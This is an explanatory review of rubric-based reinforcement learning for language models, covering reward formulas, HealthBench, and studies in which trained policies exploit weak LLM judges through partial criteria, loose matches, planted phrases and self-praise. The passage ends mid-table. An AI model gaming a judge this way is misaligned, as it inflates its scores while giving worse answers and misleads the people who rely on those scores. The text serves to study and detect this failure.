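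A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks an error. An answer that avoids an error earns the points for it. The reward is the total points earned divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs, so it falls between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks whether they can also take ibuprofen. An invented rubric might have five criteria:

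- warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (5)
- advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first (3)
- suggests another painkiller to ask about (2)
- asks which blood thinner the person takes (2)
- says that a few days of ibuprofen are safe (−4)

An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the error earns 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 points out of 16, so its reward is 12/16 = 0.75.

Training then compares this answer with others to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. In GRPO, the algorithm they used, the push each answer gets is called its advantage. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, give it as

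A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

plus a tiny number in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The table shows a group of four.

| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding and advises asking a pharmacist | 5 + 3 + 4 | 0.75 | +1.41 |
| Does the same, but says a few days are safe | 5 + 3 + 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only suggests another painkiller and asks which blood thinner | 2 + 2 + 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
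| Says nothing relevant | 0 + 4 | 0.25 | −1.41 |

The second answer contains a dangerous error and the third leaves out the warning, but both get the same reward, so training treats them alike. Whoever chose the weights treated these two faults as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

The last answer gets 0.25 for saying nothing, but this does no harm here because only the differences within the group matter. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) divides the score by the total positive weight alone. With that divisor, if errors subtract their weight, the four rewards become 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, but the advantages stay the same.

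Each advantage applies to every word of the answer, including words unrelated to the rubric, so the model can learn which sentences earn points only from comparisons across many answers.

### Other ways of using the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall than a weighted sum of separate verdicts, but it is less transparent because the judge decides how much each criterion counts. In a separate test, removing the labels marking criteria as essential or optional didn't lower the score on a medical benchmark (38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels). Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

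Viswanathan and colleagues had the judge mark each answer from 0 to 100 on each criterion, 25 times, and averaged the marks. If a program could check the criterion, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged in the program's result too. They then took two answers to each prompt and used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. All these answers came from the starting model, so the model had fewer chances to find new ways to get high marks from the judge than it would if it wrote fresh answers throughout training.

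### HealthBench as a measure and as a target

Several of these studies test their models on HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations are realistic simulations, some generated synthetically and others produced by people trying to expose weaknesses in models. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades that reply against the conversation's criteria.

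In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

The choice of grader can change scores considerably. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded one OpenAI model with two alternative graders and reported scores 6.9 and 16.3 points higher than the one OpenAI had published. HealthBench scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same grader.

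*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses HealthBench only as a measure, grading 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, without training any model on the grades. A developer can also train a model to meet the same criteria. A high score is then weaker evidence of quality, just as a long reference list means less once students know the teacher is counting references.

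In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions with the rubrics in view, then trained a small model to imitate those answers. The small model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement.

Training on different questions and rubrics avoids this. Lyu and colleagues trained a similar model on their 7,034 physician-revised rubrics, written for questions from other sources, and its score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%.

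A model can still learn what medical rubrics tend to reward. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used rubric rewards to train a medical model with 27 billion parameters. The model scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is impressive for its size, but training for this style of grading gave it an advantage over a general-purpose model. The result therefore doesn't show that it would give patients better advice.

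Scores depend on the judge as well as the rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) trains a model on machine-written rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tests it on physicians' criteria for 500 others. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judges the answers in both stages, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could also do well on the test.

### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several kinds of reward. Their best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a judge's direct score from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the improvement was up to 7%.

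The smaller gain, on GPQA, is better evidence because those questions have known correct answers. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain there could come from fitting the answers to that judge's scoring.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Basis of the training reward | HealthBench score |
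|---|---|
| Direct mark | 23.9% |
| Mark given with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer improved results almost as much as giving it a rubric written without one. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than marking against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Turning the reference answer into a rubric brought a clearer gain. Human-written rubrics did no better than rubrics made this way, although the test used human-written criteria.

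### Gains in following instructions

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on checklists for instructions that people had given to chatbots. They compared this with training on other signals, including Skywork, a leading reward model. The table gives scores on five benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Training signal | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
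|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The comparison between the two judges is the most informative because both are the same model with nearly the same prompt. Training the policy with the judge that had a checklist improved it on all five benchmarks, while training with the judge that had none made it worse on all five.

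IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions about format, so a judge's preferences can't inflate its scores. The gain on IFEval was only 1.3 points. The other benchmarks are graded at least partly by language models. The paper's title is also too strong, since Skywork did better on the two benchmarks of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

Skywork was also much better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers people had labelled as better. So the checklists gave more consistent gains even though they were less accurate on a fixed set of answers. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

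### Gains in writing

Tian and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write video scripts. Its average score rose from 63.7 to 72.0 out of 100 with a fixed rubric for each request, and to 72.8 with one fixed rubric for each type of video. These are averages over four training runs, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gains.

One model judged the scripts during training and another, GPT-5.4, graded the final ones on twelve measures. This is a better design than using one judge for both, but GPT-5.4 had also written the training rubrics, so its standards for a good script influenced both stages. Training with fixed rubrics brought much smaller gains on two established benchmarks for other kinds of text, from 8.22 to 8.26 out of 10 on one and from 4.04 to 4.15 out of 5 on the other. People also compared some of the scripts, but only to choose between fixed rubrics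 and rubrics that changed during training, so their votes don't show whether fixed rubrics had improved on the starting model.

Imitation did worse than rubric rewards in several of these experiments. In Tian and colleagues' study, training on existing scripts lowered the score to 44.0. Goel and colleagues trained a small model to copy model-written summaries of the methods in published papers. The share of criteria it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while rubric training raised it to 29.7%. But the summaries were vague and met only 24.1% of the criteria, so this wasn't a strong test of imitation.

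### What human experts preferred

Goel and colleagues provide the best evidence that people notice the improvement. They asked 25 machine learning experts to compare research plans from a model before and after rubric training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes allotted for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show which plans would have led to better research.

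During training, the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. It could supply a useful reward because it had the rubric and a reference solution, which the policy did not. The researchers also limited plans to 750 words because training had made them much longer in early experiments.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans 77.1% of the time for meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% for soundness, but only 43.7% for clarity about what to do and 36.4% for feasibility, a criterion that penalised unnecessary steps and complexity. The researchers suspect that the training judge was bad at assessing cost and effort. Its scores for the plans' efficiency rose during training, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell.

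The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps. The training judge's score kept rising, but the later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100 for the expert comparison. They could make that choice only because they had been checking the plans with a stronger judge.

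## How the judge is misled

In the research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues, the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score diverged from it. This can happen even when the rubric lists all the right criteria, because the judge can reward an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet.

One such mistake can change what the model learns. In the invented rubric about ibuprofen and blood thinners, one answer only suggested another painkiller and asked which blood thinner the person takes. It scored 0.50, the average for its group, so training made it neither more nor less likely. Suppose the judge credits this answer with the bleeding warning because it asked about the blood thinner. Its score rises to 0.81 and its advantage from 0 to +1.05, while the advantage of the answer that gave the warning falls from +1.41 to +0.77. Training now pushes hardest towards an answer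 that never mentions bleeding. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that correcting a single undeserved credit can reverse the direction in which training pushes an answer.

### Two training judges and three reference judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, designed a study to separate the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. For each subject, they trained the model twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run.

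Three leading models of early 2026 served as reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They marked the trained model's answers against the same rubrics, but their verdicts never affected the training. Since the answers, the rubrics and the scoring formula were the same, any gap between the training score and the reference score had to come from the judging. (A separate part of the study used judges who saw no rubric, to look for faults in the rubrics themselves.)

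Before training, the researchers compared both training judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of the reference judges on answers from the untrained model. The table gives percentages of all criteria.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with the majority | Gave credit wrongly | Withheld credit wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
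| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

### The exploitation rate

A rising training score can reflect both real improvement and undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated the share for which all three reference judges rejected that credit. They calculated this share, which they call the exploitation rate, every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts per subject.

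In symbols, the exploitation rate at checkpoint t is

E(t) = Σ w N(t) J(t) / Σ w N(t)

where both sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J(t) is 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2. If all three reference judges reject the criterion worth 3 and one of those worth 2, the rate is 5/12, or 42%. If only two of the three also reject the criterion worth 5, the rate stays the same, because it counts only unanimous rejections. Leaving out these doubtful cases will tend to understate the problem, as long as the reference judges are right when they all agree.

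With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The weak judge's starting rate of 39% is roughly what its ordinary mistakes would produce, even though it agreed with the majority on 83% of criteria, because the untrained model's answers met few criteria. Their reference score in medicine was only about 0.25. Suppose an answer really meets 25 criteria out of 100. At the error rates in the table, the weak judge misses about 7 of these and wrongly credits about 10 others, so more than a third of its roughly 28 credits are wrong. The same calculation gives about 18% for the strong judge, which is also roughly where its medical run began. The evidence of exploitation is therefore the rise in the weak judge's rate from its starting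 point.

Part of that climb could mean that the model was running out of real improvements, since the share of undeserved credits also rises when the model earns fewer deserved ones. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stalled and ended at 0.36. But the weak judge's score was still at or near its peak when training ended, so the model was getting more and more credit that the reference judges would not give.

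Larger models showed a similar pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reference judges rated these models' answers higher, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Did the answers get worse?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested both medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. This test doesn't depend on the three reference judges, because physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 did the grading.

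| Training step | Score with the weak judge | Score with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The model was still well ahead of where it began, so even a weak judge taught it something useful. The harm came from continuing to train after the useful part was over, and the training score gave no sign of when that was. (Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that doesn't need reference judges.)

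*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by another Scale AI team, reports a larger fall. The team trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked the results with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the hard part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

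Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in that study were in the model's favour. Late in training, it gave credit against the stronger judge's verdict on about 40% of the medical criteria, but wrongly withheld credit on no more than 3.1%. On the untrained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the same judge's mistakes in medicine had gone both ways, at 10.3% and 6.8%. The two studies used different questions, but we would expect training to produce this imbalance, because the model learns to give more of the answers that wrongly earn credit and fewer of those that are wrongly denied it. A judge whose mistakes cancel out on ordinary answers can therefore give far too much credit to a model trained on its verdicts.

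### Three kinds of mistake

From their four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. The cases split almost evenly among three kinds of mistake.

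In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might read "names the drug's main side effects and says which of them need urgent care", and the judge might give full credit to an answer that lists nausea, headache and chest pain but doesn't say which need urgent care. In most of these cases, the answer left out a whole part, as in this example. In a few, it gave too short a list, such as two symptoms where the criterion asked for three. The judges made these mistakes even though their instructions said to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

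In another 34.6%, the judge credited the answer with something it didn't say. For example, a criterion might require the answer to tell a patient to stop taking a drug before surgery. The answer says only "tell your surgeon about all your medicines", and the judge reasons that the surgeon would then give the instruction. In about half of these cases, the answer left out the main claim, as in this example. In the rest, it made the main claim but left out a reason or qualification that the criterion also required.

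The remaining 29.4% were loose matches. For example, if a criterion requires a response to say that a vaccine needs a second dose after six months, a judge might accept "some vaccines need boosters" because it is on the right topic. Less often, the judge accepted a related but different idea. An example would be accepting a statement about type 2 diabetes for a criterion about type 1.

Fan and Yoon tested whether judges give credit when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only general remarks. Of the cases where each judge had credited the full answer, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of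 cases, respectively. The required content therefore affected the verdicts somewhat, but much less than it should have. Some of it may have remained after the deletions, since a model did the editing.

In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

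### Why a better judge makes the same kinds of mistake

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake appeared in nearly the same proportions with both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from the blind spots of one particular model.

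A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes, but the policy can still benefit from them in the same three ways. A model that has learned to mention a topic without making the required claim will get less reward from a stronger judge, but it will still get some. Because the proportions are stable, a developer can check a new judge for these mistakes before training with it.

The proportions may be similar partly because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each mistake, which would make mistakes in medicine and science sound more alike. The three broad categories could also hide differences within them.

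Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had annotators label 2,458 criteria for research reports and records of coding sessions, then tested 18 models as judges. They also found judges accepting partial evidence as full success, which was one of the two main mistakes among leading models. The other was demanding something the criterion didn't ask for. Training would tend to favour responses that benefit from the first mistake over those that trigger the second.

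### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of the judge's weaknesses or exactly when the policy began to use them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a weakness of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

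The clean score is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as a particular phrase, and sets b to 1 if the answer contains it and to 0 otherwise. A worthless answer with the feature therefore gets the same reward as a half-good answer without it. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see which one accounted for the reward.

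They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on general instructions and on HealthBench questions. In each task they tested four planted preferences: certain words or phrases, a fixed structure, a polite or reassuring tone, and the model's praise for its own answer. Real judges can have such preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models score their own answers too highly on HealthBench criteria, especially criteria that describe faults, though the Llama models showed no strong self-preference.

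Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking. The planted feature spread and the total reward rose, while the clean score fell or levelled off. The researchers set the start of hacking at the first step where the bonus had created a clear gap between the total and clean scores and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 definitions of "clear" and "common" and used the step that came up most often.

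| Task | Planted preference | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Polite tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain phrases | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The onset of the fixed structure is less certain than some others. It ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the definition, because that habit spread gradually.

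### What makes a bias quick to find

The odds ratio in the table shows whether the planted feature was more common in good answers or in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of good answers contain self-praise (odds of 1 to 9) and 20% of poor answers do (odds of 1 to 4), the ratio is 1/9 divided by 1/4, or 0.44. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio above 1 means it is more common in good answers.

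The model generally found a bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads as the model improves, even without the bonus, so the model soon has many examples that earn the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training towards better answers discouraged it at first, and the bonus took much longer to outweigh that effect.

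Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, and there are exceptions. The instruction task's word preference had the highest odds ratio but only the third-earliest onset. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. In both repeats, the fixed structure had a higher odds ratio than the medical phrases, yet the model took over 180 steps longer to start exploiting it. The size of the bonus also matters, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset for the medical phrases forward from step 133 to step 70.

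A feature also has to appear in the model's answers before training can reinforce it. The two combinations that didn't lead to hacking were a polite tone in the instruction task and a fixed structure in medical answers. The researchers think the model rarely wrote in these ways and might have started earning the bonuses with more training, but they did not test this.

### What makes a bias easy to exploit

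Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. With the standard bonus, the share of medical answers using the planted phrases rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The fixed structure spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

The structure spread slowly, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%. A more capable model might therefore exploit a complicated bias faster.

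If these findings also hold for the mistakes judges make on their own, the three kinds Mahmoud and colleagues describe should be among the easiest to find and exploit. Meeting half of a compound criterion is easier than meeting all of it, and a good answer is more likely than a poor one to meet at least half of it.

The models that learned to hack the score also ended up worse at their tasks than the model trained on the clean score. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the cleanly trained one 47.4. The models that exploited the phrases and the polite tone improved only slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, while the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three hacking models did worse than the untrained one.

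A planted bias is simpler than a real one, since it has a fixed size and isn't mixed with other biases. The clean score is another model's judgement. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How far the reference judges can be trusted

Mahmoud and colleagues' results depend even more on models being good judges. To check this, they compared their judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and gives 100 for perfect agreement. The three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored just over 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

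The strong training judge was about as close to the experts as the reference judges were, and the weak judge was only around five points behind. The judges' agreement with one another would suggest a much larger difference. This may be because the strong judge and the reference judges make some of the same mistakes, which would make the strong judge's exploitation rate look lower than it is. The experts marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these judges, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the reference judges are on answers shaped by reward hacking.

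Two studies give different impressions of how often judges share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the 84 ratings on which Jev, a specialised classifier, was most confidently wrong when measured against human ratings. In those cases, three language models from different companies gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. But Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding.

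The studies measured different things. Rao and Callison-Burch selected confident mistakes, mostly on graded scales where the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges never saw. Peng and colleagues counted all mistakes on yes-or-no criteria, which are closer to those in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. Peng and colleagues' judges were wrong on fewer than one in ten of the research criteria, so even an overlap of 16% is more than chance would produce. Requiring three judges to agree removes many individual mistakes, but not those that all three make.

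Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each combination of model, subject and judge only once, so they can't say how much results vary between runs. The main finding about weak judges is still fairly secure because other teams have reproduced it. Yang and colleagues found it with a newer generation of Qwen models and a different stronger judge. Fan and Yoon, also using single runs, saw the training score rise and the reference score fall with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, so the problem isn't confined to one old judge.

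The finding that exploitation doesn't grow with a strong judge is less certain. It comes from two runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested their larger models only with the weak judge. A more capable model might learn to exploit mistakes in a strong judge that the smaller model never found.

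## What a rubric leaves out

Even a judge that made no mistakes could reward worse answers, because it can only apply the criteria in the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, or gives it too few points, a policy can neglect it to score higher on other criteria.

### A dangerous answer that ties with a safe one

This can happen with the invented rubric about ibuprofen and blood thinners. A short answer that warned of bleeding and advised asking a pharmacist scored 12 out of 16 points on it, or 0.75.

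Suppose a longer answer gives the same warning (5 points) and advice (3), suggests another painkiller (2) and asks which blood thinner the person takes (2), but ends by saying that a few days of ibuprofen are safe. It misses the 4 points for avoiding that error, so it scores 12 out of 16, which is also 0.75. Training will push the model equally towards both answers, although the longer one could put the reader in hospital.

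HealthBench's formula, which subtracts points for errors and divides by the positive points alone, also produces a tie, at 0.67.

An answer that met all four positive criteria and avoided the error would score 1, so the rubric puts the best answer first. But a model learns by comparing the answers it writes. If none of them is perfect, the rubric has to rank flawed answers correctly too.

If the error were worth 5 points instead of 4, the short answer would win by 13 points to 12. It would fall behind again if the rubric had one more 2-point criterion that only the longer answer met. The short answer is sure to win only if the error is worth more points than all the optional extras combined. A weighted sum puts a useful suggestion and a false reassurance on the same scale, so enough suggestions can make up for the reassurance.

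An error that the rubric doesn't mention doesn't lower the score. If the long answer suggested paracetamol at twice the maximum dose, it would still earn the 2 points for suggesting another painkiller.

### Qualities that share a limited resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a proxy leaves out some of the qualities a designer cares about. Their model makes four main assumptions:

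- The true value rises with every quality, and each quality has a minimum.
- The qualities share a limited resource. Once it runs out, one quality can rise only if another falls.
- The proxy counts only some of the qualities, and it rises with each of those.
- Optimisation goes on until the proxy is as high as it can get.

They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every quality the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise one that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the state couldn't have been final.

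For example, suppose a writer has nine units of effort to divide between coverage, layout and accuracy, and each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best plan is to spend three units on each, for a total value of 3√3, or 5.20. A proxy that counts only coverage and layout scores this plan at 2√3, or 3.46.

The proxy is highest when coverage and layout get 4.5 units each and accuracy gets none. The proxy and the true total are then both 2√4.5, or 4.24, because accuracy adds nothing to the true total. Compared with the best plan, the proxy is 22% higher and the true total is 18% lower.

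| Units spent on accuracy | Units spent on each counted quality | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

A policy that started in the top row and moved down the table would improve at first, then get worse until it was back at its starting value. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall with reward models, but here the score has no noise. Taking the last unit away from accuracy lowers the true total the most, by 0.76, while raising the proxy by 0.24.

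The result isn't always harmful. A policy that started with more than eight units on accuracy would end up better than it started, even after full optimisation, because it had put so little into the other two qualities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that driving the uncounted qualities to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", as could happen if those qualities matter very little.

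Another of their theorems gives conditions under which optimising the proxy is certain to leave the designer worse off in the end, whichever qualities the proxy counts and whatever algorithm does the optimising. Roughly, the conditions are that each further increase in any one quality brings less benefit for the resources it uses, and that some uncounted quality can fall low enough. In the example with nine units, the damage stops at 4.24 because accuracy can't be worth less than zero. Medical advice can have a large negative value, since a false statement may injure someone.

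Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising a proxy that counts only two of these, whichever two they are, eventually leaves total value lower than at the start.

Language models fit these assumptions only partly. A model can write a longer answer to cover another topic without cutting anything. A model that is still bad at a task can also get better at several things at once, and developers usually stop training long before the score reaches its maximum. But readers have limited time, and a longer answer uses more of it. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which qualities are at risk than for predicting that they will disappear.

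### Paying for measurable work

Economists had already studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who have several tasks, or one task with several aspects. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

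Factory work has the same problem. Workers who earn a fixed amount per item may produce more items of lower quality. If the employer finds a way to guarantee quality, the workers may take less care of shared machines.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that paying for results directs workers' attention as well as encouraging effort. The incentive for a measurable task should therefore be weaker when other tasks competing for the worker's time are hard to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is the best contract, even if the employer can measure part of the work well. They suggest this could help explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage.

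A fixed wage can work only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus. Similarly, a language model that has already learned to write fairly accurate, focused answers keeps those habits until training changes them, even if the rubric doesn't reward them. On this view, a little rubric training could be better than a lot, even with a perfect judge.

The economists also recommend giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, so that strong incentives for the first worker don't draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks. That doesn't work for a medical answer, which has to be complete, accurate and brief at once.

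Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a case from England's health service in the 2000s. The government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, and some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations, which the targets didn't count, so that staff could work in the emergency department instead.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

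Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical model they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The three reference judges compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

The two methods contradicted each other on most prompts. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither method gave a tie (70%), the judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't.

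The judges working without rubrics also marked each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

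All three judges gave the trained model higher marks for completeness and lower marks overall. The overall mark also fell in the other three main training runs. With a stronger training judge, the fall was less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science. Even in the best case, science with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons.

### Criteria for including and avoiding

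Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics ask for too much and forbid too little. They used a language model to sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something such as an error or irrelevant text, carried 8.6%. (The rest fitted neither group.)

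| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by the original model | Met by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
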